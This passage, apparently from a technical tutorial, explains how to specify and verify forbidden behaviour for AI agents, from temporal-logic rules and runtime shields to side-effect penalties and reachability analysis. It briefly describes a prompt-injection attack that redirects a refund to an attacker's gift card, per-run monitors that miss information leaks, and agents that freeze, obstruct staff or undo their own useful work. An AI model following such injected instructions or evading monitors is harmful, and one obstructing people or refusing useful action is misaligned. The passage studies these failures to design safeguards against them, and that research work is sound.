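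The memory also has to be accurate. Sankar and colleagues log an approved call before the tool runs, so an agent that gets no response can't repeat a one-time operation while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. They deny a call when data that a rule needs is missing, because otherwise a lost revocation record would look the same as no revocation.

### Two rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "once" to ordinary logic. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it has become the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents. In the rules below, G means "at every step", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". ONCE and SINCE refer to the run so far, as in the rule language of Sankar and colleagues.

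*For every object o:* G( delete(o) → ONCE approved(o) )

Under this rule, the agent may delete an object only if someone approved deleting that object earlier in the run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a rule of this form for irreversible actions in general. The rule must tie each approval to a specific object, because otherwise a single approval would permit every later deletion.

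G( send → (¬revoked SINCE granted) )

The formula requires that whenever the agent sends something, the user has granted access earlier and hasn't revoked it since. Ray's example policy, "after the user revokes access, send nothing further", is similar, but the two differ on the run "grant, revoke, grant, send". The formula allows the final send, while Ray's wording, taken literally, forbids it because revocation is permanent. People who agree on the English sentence may disagree about this case without noticing.

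Formalizing a rule can also lose part of it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a shop's policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the user's account. The formula requires either the original method or a payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". The paper calls this a faithful translation, but on its own the formula would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card. Sankar and colleagues open their paper with an attack of this type, in which an injected instruction makes a retail agent use the attacker's gift card. Their policy denies the call partly because the card isn't on the customer's account.

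### Requirements that no single run violates

Non-interference requires that secrets have no influence on what outsiders can observe. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Two calendars have the same free slots, but one busy slot is an ordinary meeting on the first calendar and a confidential interview on the second. The assistant offers slot 10 for the first calendar and slot 11 for the second. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the choice between them depends on the secret, which violates non-interference.

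No choice of F captures this leak. If F contains neither run, the leaking assistant counts as safe. If F contains the run with the interview and slot 11, the definition also rejects an assistant that offers slot 11 whatever the reason for the busy slot, even though that assistant leaks nothing. The same argument applies to the other run. Safety in two sets of environments also no longer implies safety in their union, because the leaking assistant passes on each calendar separately and fails only when E contains both.

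Pandey and colleagues prove the corresponding result for monitors. A monitor that judges runs individually and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this requirement. They also had nine language models judge the calendar runs action by action. Eight approved every action in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked at least one action in three trials. When the models were given both runs together, eight flagged the pair every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

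*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the general concept. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of trajectories, so it classifies whole systems, rather than single runs, as acceptable or unacceptable. For some hyperproperties, at most k finite runs are enough to demonstrate any violation. The paper shows that these become ordinary safety properties of k copies of the system running side by side. For the assistant, analysts would run two copies on calendars that differ only in the secret and forbid any state in which the copies have made different offers. An assistant with 1,000 states then requires a search over 1,000,000 pairs of states.

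A live shield has access to only one of the two calendars. It could block every offer once the assistant has read the reasons, but that would also block harmless offers. The operator can avoid the problem by showing the assistant only which slots are free, so that its offers cannot depend on anything secret. However, the assistant then cannot use the reasons for legitimate purposes either.

Tracking secret data through a single run is difficult because a program can reveal information by skipping a step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example in which a variable, "rich", starts out true and is set to false only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that assignment, so a tracker that marks variables as secret only when they are assigned leaves "rich" unmarked and lets out an email that depends on it. To address this, the paper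 presents a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof of non-interference for every program in it, although a program may still leak information by failing to finish.

An assistant that picks a free slot by tossing a coin will sometimes make different offers on the two calendars without leaking anything. For agents that choose randomly, the requirement therefore has to compare the probabilities of the offers. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs can settle this comparison with certainty for every possible agent.

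F cannot express limits on probability, for a similar reason. Suppose two agents can produce exactly the same trajectories, including some with a forbidden deletion, but one agent deletes in one run out of a thousand and the other in half of its runs. A 1% limit would permit the first agent and rule out the second, but no choice of F can distinguish them because their reachable sets are identical. F still defines the event, but the permitted frequency has to be a separate number, as ε was earlier. The same is true of limits on averages across runs. Clarkson and Schneider note that "the mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" is a property of single runs, whereas the same limit on the mean over all executions is not.

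Requirements that something remain possible don't fit directly either. In an example from *CaMeLoT*, a user asks an agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction, so the change must remain reachable after the agent has checked. If the agent doesn't change the password during a run, the run doesn't show whether it could have. With a model of the system, analysts can compute the states from which the change is still possible and forbid the rest, but F may then be wrong if the model is.

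### What a shield can enforce when actions are irreversible

Ray asks which policies a gate can enforce if it must decide on each action before it takes effect and can't undo anything afterwards. The gate sees the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the recipient is on an approved list. Its memory consists of a finite set of internal states plus stored values and counters. The gate must be sound, meaning it never lets a bad prefix through, and transparent, meaning it never alters a compliant run.

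Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a nonempty policy (one that permits at least one trajectory) exactly when the policy is a safety property and a machine with this type of memory can recognize its acceptable prefixes.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recognizer and blocks any action that would make the prefix bad. The gate is sound because no bad prefix takes effect. It never interferes with a compliant run because such a run contains no bad prefix.

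For the other direction, suppose the policy isn't a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite run x in which every finite beginning could still be completed acceptably. If an agent proposes the actions of x to the gate one at a time, then at each step some compliant run has the same history and the same proposed action. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action in the compliant run. Since the gate has the same information in both cases, it also allows the action in x. It therefore allows all of x, which is forbidden, so it isn't sound. An enforceable policy must therefore be a safety property, and the gate supplies the recognizer, since a prefix is acceptable exactly when the gate would allow all of it.

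A transparent gate can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed." It has to allow the payment because the run "pay, confirm" is compliant. If no confirmation ever follows, the gate could not have detected this when the payment went out, and it can't get the money back. Older theory includes monitors that hold a payment in a buffer and release it when the confirmation arrives. An operator who can place a hold on the money instead of transferring it regains the ability to wait for confirmation, because the hold is reversible.

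The theorem assumes that the answers to the yes-or-no questions are correct. Only a fallible classifier can answer "does this email contain personal data?", and Ray analyzes and tests the resulting errors separately. The theorem also assumes that blocking an action has no effect and takes no time, so it doesn't cover a ten-minute deadline, because time keeps passing while actions are blocked.

An operator willing to give up transparency can enforce a stricter safety property instead. For instance, the gate could block any payment that doesn't include its confirmation in the same transaction, but this would also block some payments that would have been confirmed later.

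### Checking whether a rule set forbids anything

A mistake in a rule can stop it from ever applying, so an obvious check is whether a rule set forbids anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every rule set with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, because two such counters can simulate any computer program. In the proof, each action called "tick" carries out one instruction of a given program, and the only forbidden event is reaching the halt instruction. The rule set therefore forbids something exactly when the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program. The same obstacle affects reachability calculations for arbitrary programs. A shield can still enforce these rules, since it only has to carry out one instruction per action and check the result.

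The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and each recipient's counters are independent of everyone else's. Ray shows that it is then in PSPACE, meaning that the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule set, although the running time may grow exponentially. Two simplifications make this possible, and neither loses any accuracy:

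- With a cap of $500, totals of $501 and $5 million are equivalent, because the total never comes back down.
- If any recipient's cap can be exceeded, it can be exceeded in a run that involves only that recipient, so the algorithm needs to examine just one.

This class covers spending caps, revocation, authentication before access and daily limits. Daily limits use a new counter each day, so counters never have to reset, but a trusted clock has to supply the date.

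A small change can take a rule outside the class. A spending cap falls outside if refunds reduce the total, because the counter can then go down. "Refunds to a customer never exceed purchases" also falls outside, because it compares two counters. Such rules may still be checkable, but Ray's result doesn't guarantee it. A cap on gross payments stays inside the class, which is a good reason to prefer it when either cap would do.

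### From a harm in plain words to a specification

To write a harm as a forbidden trajectory, a designer first describes it in one sentence, such as "a supplier gets paid twice for one invoice". Whether to forbid it is a separate decision. The designer then finds the earliest irreversible step, which here is the second payment request, long before an accountant notices the missing money. If the agent retries after a timeout, the retry is the dangerous step, because nobody knows yet whether the first payment went through.

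The next task is to list the facts needed to recognize the violation at that step. Here they are the invoice number, whether an earlier request for that invoice went out, and whether the bank definitely rejected that request. Whether the first payment has been confirmed would be the wrong fact to use, since it is still unconfirmed during the timeout.

How a harm can be written depends on what evidence an investigator would need to prove it occurred. If a snapshot of the system is enough, the harm can be written as a set of forbidden states. If the investigator needs the log up to that step, as with the double payment, the state must also include memory of earlier events. If later events could always show that the agent met the requirement, the requirement needs a deadline. If proof takes a second run with a different secret, or a count over many runs, no forbidden set F is enough on its own.

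| Harm | Earliest irreversible step | Facts needed | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund goes to a stranger's card | The refund request | Whose card it is | Forbidden states |
| A supplier gets more than $500 in a day | The transfer that crosses $500 | Total for that supplier and day | Forbidden states with a running total |
| A customer pays and never gets a receipt | The payment | Time since payment; whether a receipt arrived | Liveness, so add a deadline |
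| Offered slots reveal a confidential interview | Sending the offer | What the agent would have offered without the interview | Comparison of runs |
| More than one answer in 1,000 gives a wrong dose | Each wrong answer | Error rate over all runs | Limit on probability |

If nobody records a fact the rule depends on, the operator has to start logging it before the rule can work. If a fact needs judgment, such as whether a dose is wrong, the specification also has to name who or what makes that judgment.

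## Deciding what to forbid

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to manage its vaccine fridge. The agent can change the thermostat, order stock, edit the stock records and email the staff. The vaccines spoil if they get warmer than 8°C. The first draft of F contains the trajectories in which the agent deletes stock records or spends more than $5,000 in a week. An agent that switches off the fridge to save electricity does neither. Because the draft doesn't forbid letting the vaccines spoil, this agent counts as safe, and a correct proof could show that it meets the definition.

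The clinic might respond by forbidding every change to the thermostat. If the compressor then weakens and the fridge starts to warm, the agent isn't allowed to increase the cooling. It can comply by doing nothing while the vaccines spoil. If F also forbids spoiled vaccines, and no one on the staff answers email at night, no policy is safe. A forbidden region that is too broad pushes agents toward inaction, which can be harmful, as in the earlier case of the agent that refuses to steer a car.

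Experts sometimes forbid too much and sometimes too little. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-written rules for two kinds of agent. The rules for agents that run code raised 31 false alarms and missed one harmful run. The rules for household robots raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 harmful runs.

### Listing bad outcomes

The most direct method is to list what must not happen. This works well "if we know exactly what the agent must avoid", as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) put it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a rule blocks destructive commands unless they target temporary files, but it misses deletions made through Python's shutil.rmtree function. The designer can add that function to the list, but other harms come from combinations of actions, such as reading a password file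 and then contacting an outside server.

AutoSpec, a tool by Ma and colleagues, revises such lists using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules combine predicates, which are true-or-false tests such as "calls the network". AutoSpec finds the unsafe runs that the rules missed and the safe runs that they flagged. A solver then searches for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of every missed run and of no wrongly flagged run. AutoSpec turns the result into candidate edits, scores them on the labelled runs, keeps the best one and repeats. In one example, the initial rule flags every network call. AutoSpec first adds an exception for package managers, which download software for legitimate reasons, and then a branch for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside machine.

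The paper reports results as F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harms caught. F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.98 for the code agents and from 0.49 to 0.93 for the robots. The paper describes these as results on held-out runs, but the robot counts add up to all 52 harmful runs in the dataset. In a separate, more informative test, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks. On the rest, it scored 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots, missing about 8% of the harmful code runs and 11% of the harmful robot runs. Even the code score may be inflated, because the researchers had a language model generate safe runs that avoided triggering the security predicates, which makes safe and unsafe runs easier to separate than they would be in daily use.

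AutoSpec can only recombine the 16 to 24 predicates it has for each domain, and it learns only from past harms that a reviewer recognized. Whenever it adds a branch, F grows and the operator needs a new proof.

### Listing permitted changes

*Worrying about the Vase* (2018), by the AI researcher Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout), proposes the reverse, called whitelisting, which allows a few effects and penalizes all others. The agent assigns probabilities to what each object might be. If an action shifts 90 percentage points of probability from "vase" to "shards", the agent receives a penalty proportional to that shift, unless the change is on the whitelist. Designers can build the whitelist from videos of acceptable changes. Each entry allows a change in only one direction, so allowing the agent to mend a vase doesn't allow it to break one.

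In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases on its way to the goal. Under moderate sensor noise, an agent that used whitelisting finished every world without a side effect.

TurnTrout argues that an incomplete whitelist causes missed opportunities but not unsafe behavior. The clinic's fridge is a counterexample if the whitelist omits "thermostat turned down". TurnTrout also describes several harms that whitelisting would miss. Passing a magnet over a hard drive erases the data, but the object is still a hard drive. A slow enough change looks like sensor noise. If the agent starts representing a tiled floor as many separate tiles, removing a tile may no longer count as breaking the floor.

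A whitelisting agent can also be "clingy", meaning it stops other people from making changes that aren't on the list. When a nurse uses the last dose, a full vial becomes an empty one. If that change isn't listed, the agent has a reason to keep the nurse away from the fridge. TurnTrout worries that the easiest way to avoid penalties may be to put objects into some kind of protected stasis.

### Penalizing lost options

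Krakovna and colleagues don't need a list of objects. Their measure, relative reachability, penalizes an agent for putting future states out of reach. For a current state s and a comparison state s′, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all N possible states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest deterministic case, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from s′ but can't reach from s.

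For example, a room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach two, so the penalty is 0.5. After breaking both it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75.

An older approach penalizes the agent only for losing the ability to return to the comparison state. Its penalty is 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this the "what the hell effect". Relative reachability reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In a room with ten vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the penalty and breaking the last adds about 0.001, because each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could correct this, but someone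 would have to supply the weights.

The choice of comparison state affects the agent's incentives. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible event, whoever causes it. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, and the agent took the dish away. If the comparison is instead with what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own useful work. When Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from the belt, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted.

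They therefore compare each action with skipping only that action, and follow both cases forward in time to include delayed effects. This removed both problems in their tests, but the method still fails when inaction is dangerous. On a winding road, skipping almost any steering action would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Following the road would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general.

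Whitelisting and relative reachability are both penalties, which the agent weighs against its reward. Krakovna and colleagues chose this form because a hard ban on irreversible actions would stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. The robot can easily walk around a vase, so a moderate penalty deters it from breaking the vase but not the eggs. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, so to forbid a region outright, the designer has to set a maximum penalty, and that limit could again stop the robot from breaking eggs.

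### Boundaries between agents

Both methods treat people the same way as vases. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) calls boundaries "a key missing concept from utility theory". A boundary separates a person or other living system from everything else. One way to formalize it is as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all influence between inside and outside. F would contain the trajectories in which the agent violates someone's boundary, for example by injuring them.

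In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, David Dalrymple (davidad) says he wants to formalize prohibitions on doing harm and disrespecting autonomy. His most ambitious version would also prohibit excluding humans from cooperation. He says the idea could forbid too much, since an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour even if the patient had consented. "Boundary protocols", which say how people can open their own boundaries, would address this, but Dalrymple doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics. He also agrees that boundaries don't cover everything, including clean air and clean water, which designers would have to list separately.

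A commenter on the dialogue asks how much of a toxin one person can give another before it violates a boundary, with the examples of carbon dioxide in breath and a little or a lot of alcohol. Both substances cross the body's surface, so the designer still needs a threshold for each substance.

### Comparing with doing nothing

Another option is to limit how much harm the agent adds. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British government research programme, mentions specifications that cap the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". If 2% of vaccine batches spoil without the agent, the clinic might allow 2.1% with it. An agent can then pass even though fridges sometimes break. Because this limits a probability, it needs a number in addition to F.

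The result depends on what "doing nothing" means. Before the clinic had the agent, a nurse checked the fridge every morning. If doing nothing means never having deployed the agent, the nurse still checks and 2% of batches spoil. If it means stopping the agent today, nobody checks and perhaps 30% spoil. A careless agent that lets 20% spoil fails the first comparison but passes the second. The second standard also becomes more lenient as people come to depend on the agent, so "never deployed" seems the better choice, although its probabilities become harder to estimate the longer the old routine has been gone.

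### When a loss counts as a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also compare deploying the agent with not deploying it, and add a scale for how bad the difference is. They start with a reward function that represents the designer's preferences over states. An agent's performance, V, is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

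The first reference point is the baseline value, V∅, the expected total if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below V∅ is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it.

The second is the orthogonal value, V⊥. It is the expected total for a random trajectory that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one the shortest program can describe. Marklund and colleagues illustrate it with Minecraft, a game about building things out of blocks. If random blocks replace a city that people spent years building, everything they valued is gone, but the result is unlikely to resemble the city they would hate most. Marklund and colleagues prefer this reference point to the worst possible outcome because they are concerned about agents that destroy things as a by-product of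 some other goal, rather than agents that set out to do harm.

Performance is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

If V∅ is greater than V⊥, this is equivalent to saying that the agent has lost at least a share η of the distance between them:

(V∅ − V) / (V∅ − V⊥) ≥ η.

The paper's numerical example is a grid with a good location, which the designer wants the world to be near, and a bad location, which the designer wants it to avoid. Without the agent, people gradually move the world toward the good location. V∅ is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state people have already achieved and 3.7 from their future improvements. V⊥ is 0, because a trajectory unrelated to the designer's preferences is as likely to be near the bad location as the good one. If η is 0.5, the threshold is 3.9. In the table below, the value for "stay" follows from the paper's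 figures, and the other values of V are made up.

| Agent | V | Share lost | Catastrophic at η = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves slightly on what people would do | 8.0 | None | No |
| Has a small accident | 7.4 | 5% | No |
| Always chooses "stay" | 4.1 | 47% | No |
| Undoes most of what people achieved | 1.0 | 87% | Yes |
| Moves the world toward the bad location | −1.0 | 113% | Yes |

In this model, the agent's actions replace those of the people, so always choosing "stay" freezes the world in its current state. This destroys nothing that exists, but it loses 47% of the distance because the improvements never happen. An agent that does nothing can therefore be much worse than no agent, and at η = 0.4 this loss would be a catastrophe.

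The definition requires the designer to provide probabilities for the possible reward functions, for the current state of the world, and for how the world changes with and without the agent. The designer also chooses η, the programming language that determines what is "simplest", and the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count. The grid example uses a discount factor of 0.9, so everything after the first 50 steps makes up about 0.5% of the total weight, and an agent that ruined the world at that point would barely lower its score.

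The definition also uses an average over possible runs, assessed before deployment, so it doesn't provide a forbidden region. Suppose an agent produces a total of 8.0 in 99 runs out of 100 and destroys everything of value in the other, which gives a total of 0. Its performance is 7.92, which is better than having no agent, but it would violate a reachability claim that forbids such destruction. A designer could instead forbid every trajectory whose total is below 3.9, but F would then also contain disasters in which the agent played no part.

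### Conditions that depend on meaning

A program can test exactly whether an order exceeds $5,000, but not whether an email contains private data. An appointment time may be private if the agent sends it to the patient's employer, but not if it sends it to the patient. Designers therefore leave the decision to a person or a language model, and the shield enforces whatever that judge decides. The clinic could prove that its agent never sends an email flagged as private and still leak a diagnosis that the judge failed to recognize.

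Making the judge stricter lets fewer leaks through but blocks more harmless emails. Suppose 10 of 1,000 emails contain private data. A strict setting might block all 10 but also 60 harmless emails, which makes the forbidden region too broad. A lenient setting might block only 5 harmless emails but leave 2 of the 10 leaks outside the region. Someone has to decide which error is worse for this clinic, and the specification should record that decision and the judge's version, because a new version may classify the same emails differently.

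Sometimes the designer can replace a question about what data means with one about where it came from. The clinic could forbid any email to an outside address after the agent has opened a patient's record. A program can test this exactly, but the rule also stops patients from receiving their own results. An exception for the address in that patient's record fixes this. The AutoSpec rule about reading credentials and then contacting an outside machine works similarly. Such rules miss private data from a source that nobody marked as private, such as a chat in which a patient describes symptoms.

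The same difficulty can be hidden in physical conditions. One of AutoSpec's robot predicates tests whether the robot is near a danger zone. A program can compute the distance to a stove, but someone has to decide how close counts as "near".

### Regions defined on text or on outcomes

F can contain trajectories in which the agent produces certain text, or trajectories in which certain events occur in the world. A filter can check text before it has any effect, without a model of the environment. But it can block harmless text and miss harmful actions. The command "rm -rf /", which tries to delete everything on a computer, does no damage when it appears in a tutorial, and an agent can delete the same files without using that command.

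Forbidding the state "the stock records are gone and no backup exists" covers every way of losing the records. But to prevent that state, a shield has to predict what each proposed command will do, which may be impossible for an arbitrary program.

To combine the two kinds of region, the designer can define F by the outcome and then look for a simple rule on commands that blocks every route to it. For the stock records, the clinic could let the agent delete files only through a tool that makes a backup first. The rule would also block some harmless commands, but the designer could check it for omissions against the outcome, which isn't possible with a rule about text alone.

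Deciding what to forbid is harder when the harm depends on how someone responds to the text. For example, a rule that every microwave instruction must name a safe container protects a child only if the child follows the instruction.

### Only catastrophes, or all harms?

Dalrymple wants a small forbidden region. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes his hypothesis that people can find a set of understandable features of finite trajectories such that keeping all of them near zero is feasible and makes humanity's survival very likely. The region would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not deaths from cancer, which develops inside a person's own boundary. A small region is easier to specify and leaves more policies safe. A respondent in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite set of prohibitions can ensure survival,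 and warns that following only such a set could lead to a dystopia.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should cover all harms from AI systems. They point out that small and large harms often share a cause. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of their training data. They also warn that if "safety" refers only to future catastrophes, companies can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They answer the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophes by arguing that work on catastrophes would still get priority wherever it does the most to reduce harm.

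Their argument is about a field of research, where researchers can rank harms by importance. This reply doesn't carry over to F, because F has no ranking. An agent that sends one email to the wrong clinic enters F just like one that destroys every vaccine in the country. If F contains every minor harm, almost every agent will fail, and the operator won't learn from the failure whether a catastrophe is possible.

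It is better to use several regions, each with its own limit. The clinic might accept a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing all its stock and a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending a record to the wrong person, and simply count rude replies. Minor harms are then still recorded, which partly answers the worry about companies, and the claim about catastrophes keeps its meaning.

People will disagree about these limits. Suppose patients want the chance of a misdirected record to be at most one in a million, the staff would accept one in ten thousand, and the owner one in a thousand. Using the strictest limit gives every group a veto and may rule out every useful agent, while using the middle one lets people who bear little of the risk outvote the patients. Ammann's plan treats the question as unsolved and calls for research on public deliberation and on bargaining methods for combining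 preferences. If nobody sets a limit, the software will use whatever default value an engineer left in it. Until there is a better answer, an operator can reasonably set the limits for harms that fall on the operator. A regulator should set them for harms to people who never agreed to the risk, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed for braking distances.

### Checking a draft

Ammann observes that as AI systems take over proving things, trust comes to depend on the specifications and their assumptions. The programme calls for tools that find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in the specifications. The clinic can do much of this by hand.

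To find disasters that the rules permit, the designer can ask a colleague to describe the worst week the clinic could have without the agent breaking a rule. The colleague would probably soon mention switching off the fridge. The designer can also write past incidents as trajectories and check whether F contains them. For each forbidden command, someone should check whether another tool has the same effect. An AI system can help if the designer gives it the rules and rewards it for finding harmful runs that comply with them.

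To find good conduct that F forbids, the designer can replay a month of work by competent staff and examine every run that falls in F. Ordinary logs contain few emergencies, so the designer should add some, including the failing compressor. The designer should also test the policy of stopping immediately in every admissible environment. If that policy enters F, the designer has to find another that doesn't. If it is the only policy that stays out of F, then F is too broad.

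The people who wrote the rules share the same blind spots, so others should review the rules. One exercise is to give half the reviewers the rules in English and the other half the formal version, and have everyone sort the same 20 runs into allowed and forbidden. Where the two groups disagree, the translation has probably changed the meaning. Reviewing is easier when the rules are readable. Ten practitioners in the AutoSpec study rated its rules 4.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.45 for a language model's explanations of its own verdicts.

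The reviewers should include people the agent can affect. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind had focus groups from marginalized communities in the United States write rules for how models should behave, according to Stanford Ethics in Society. At the clinic, the nurse who used to check the fridge may know that staff prop its door open during deliveries, which the designer hasn't considered and the model of the fridge doesn't include.

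## Computing whether the forbidden region can be reached

Once E and F are written down, a safety claim can be checked by calculation. A computer can do this exactly if the system has a manageable number of states. If the system involves continuous quantities such as speed or temperature, analysts usually compute a set somewhat larger than the reachable set and check that instead. For arbitrary programs, no method gives the right answer every time.

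### Working backwards from the harm

For a finite system, the procedure starts from the forbidden states:

1. Put every forbidden state in a set.
2. Add every state from which some permitted action can lead into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The procedure always stops because there are only finitely many states to add. If the starting state isn't in the final set, no policy that keeps to the permitted actions can reach F. To check whether a safe policy exists, the analyst changes step 2 to add a state only if every permitted action could lead into the set. The states left outside then form the safe set.

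The earlier example of the full disk shows how the set grows. The agent must neither delete the file without approval nor let the disk fill up. Suppose each step uses one unit of free space, and the owner either approves a request within that step or stays silent. With one unit left and no approval, deleting is forbidden and anything else fills the disk, so this state is added to the set. With two units left, the agent can ask, but if the owner stays silent, it will reach the one-unit state. The two-unit state is therefore added too. The same reasoning applies to three units and so on, so no amount of free space makes a safe policy possible.

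If the computer records which states it has visited, it examines each transition only once. The difficulty is the number of states, since 30 true-or-false facts give about a billion and 60 give about a billion billion. Verification tools can handle more states by storing formulas that each describe many of them, but those formulas can also grow too large.

### The worst-case risk

If the transition probabilities are known, the same backward calculation gives a risk. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of reaching F from state s within k steps, over all policies that use only permitted actions. It is 1 if s is forbidden. For every other state, V₀(s) = 0 and

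Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where a ranges over the permitted actions, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is the transition kernel. For each action, the analyst averages the risk of the next states, and then takes the action with the highest average. Because of this maximum, the analyst doesn't need a model of the agent.

Suppose the file agent's owner approves each request with probability 0.9, and an approved deletion affects the wrong folder with probability 0.02. F now contains wrong-folder deletions as well as unapproved ones. A shield blocks unapproved deletion. If the owner doesn't answer, the agent may ask again.

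| Steps left | Risk once approved | Risk from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.018 = 0.0198 |

With one step left, the agent has no time to get approval and then delete, so the risk is 0. As the horizon grows, the risk approaches 0.02, because an agent that keeps asking almost certainly gets to delete once.

If the shield permits unapproved deletion, the risk from the start is 1, even for a single step, because the permitted policy that deletes immediately is certain to reach F. This value doesn't predict what any particular agent will do. Removing the shield in this way also helps check the model. If the risk hadn't changed, the model would probably have been missing the harm that the shield is supposed to prevent.

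If the operator knows only that the misfire rate is at most 0.05, the worst case uses 0.05 throughout. The three-step bound is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.045, or 0.0495. In less simple cases, the recursion also maximizes over the possible probabilities at each step. (Limits estimated from logs bring their own error, which needs a separate allowance.)

Replacing the maximum over actions with a minimum gives the lowest risk that any permitted policy can achieve. In the full-disk example, ignoring misfires, that risk is 0.1 with two units of free space, 0.01 with three and 0.001 with four. Each extra unit cuts the risk tenfold, although the strict calculation found no safe policy in any of these cases.

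### Continuous systems and the safety value function

A car's speed and distance can take infinitely many values, so a computer can't list its states. Analysts instead give each state x a margin l(x), which is positive outside the forbidden region and negative inside it. The safety value function, S(x), is the best achievable value of the closest approach to failure:

S(x) = max over policies, min over disturbances, of the smallest l along the trajectory.

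The safe set consists of the states where S is positive.

The car discussed earlier, travelling at 20 m/s, needs 60 m to stop if its brakes can slow it by only 4 m/s². With 100 m of clear road, it can stop 40 m short of the obstacle, so S is 40. With 55 m of clear road, the current margin is still positive, but S is −5 because even the best braking would need 5 m more.

The analyst can compute S backwards in short time steps:

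Sₖ(x) = min{ l(x), maxᵤ min_d Sₖ₋₁(x′) }, with S₀ = l,

where u is the control input, d is the disturbance and x′ is the next state. The outer minimum keeps a record of the closest approach, so a later recovery can't erase an earlier collision. If the system moves according to dx/dt = f(x, u, d), shrinking the time step turns this recursion into a partial differential equation:

min{ l(x) − S, ∂S/∂t + maxᵤ min_d ∇S · f(x, u, d) } = 0,

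with S = l at the end of the horizon. This is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The solution also provides a shield, which lets the agent act freely until S is close to zero and then applies the input that keeps S as high as possible.

The usual way to solve the equation is to store S at the points of a grid. With 100 values for each variable, every added variable multiplies the number of points by 100. The car's speed and distance need 10,000 points. Six variables need a trillion points, which take up about 8 terabytes at eight bytes each. A quadrotor drone described by 12 variables needs 10²⁴ points.

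Describing the system differently can sometimes reduce the number of variables. For two aircraft flying level at constant speeds, only their relative position and heading matter, so three variables can replace six. Researchers also train neural networks to approximate S, including for language models, but they then need separate evidence that the approximation is safe.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety without a grid or a calculation of the reachable set. It is a function B with three properties:

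- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every forbidden state.
- No step leads from a state where B ≤ 0 to one where B > 0.

These conditions express Lamport's idea of an invariant in numbers.

Suppose the clinic's fridge starts at 5°C, and at each step its controller removes half of any deviation from 5°C. Warm deliveries and open doors can then shift the temperature by up to 1°C:

x′ = 5 + 0.5(x − 5) + w, with |w| ≤ 1.

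The vaccines spoil above 8°C. The barrier function B(x) = x − 7, where x is the temperature, equals −2 at the starting temperature of 5°C and is greater than 1 at every forbidden temperature. If x is at most 7, the next temperature is at most 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, so the temperature stays at or below 7°C for any number of steps.

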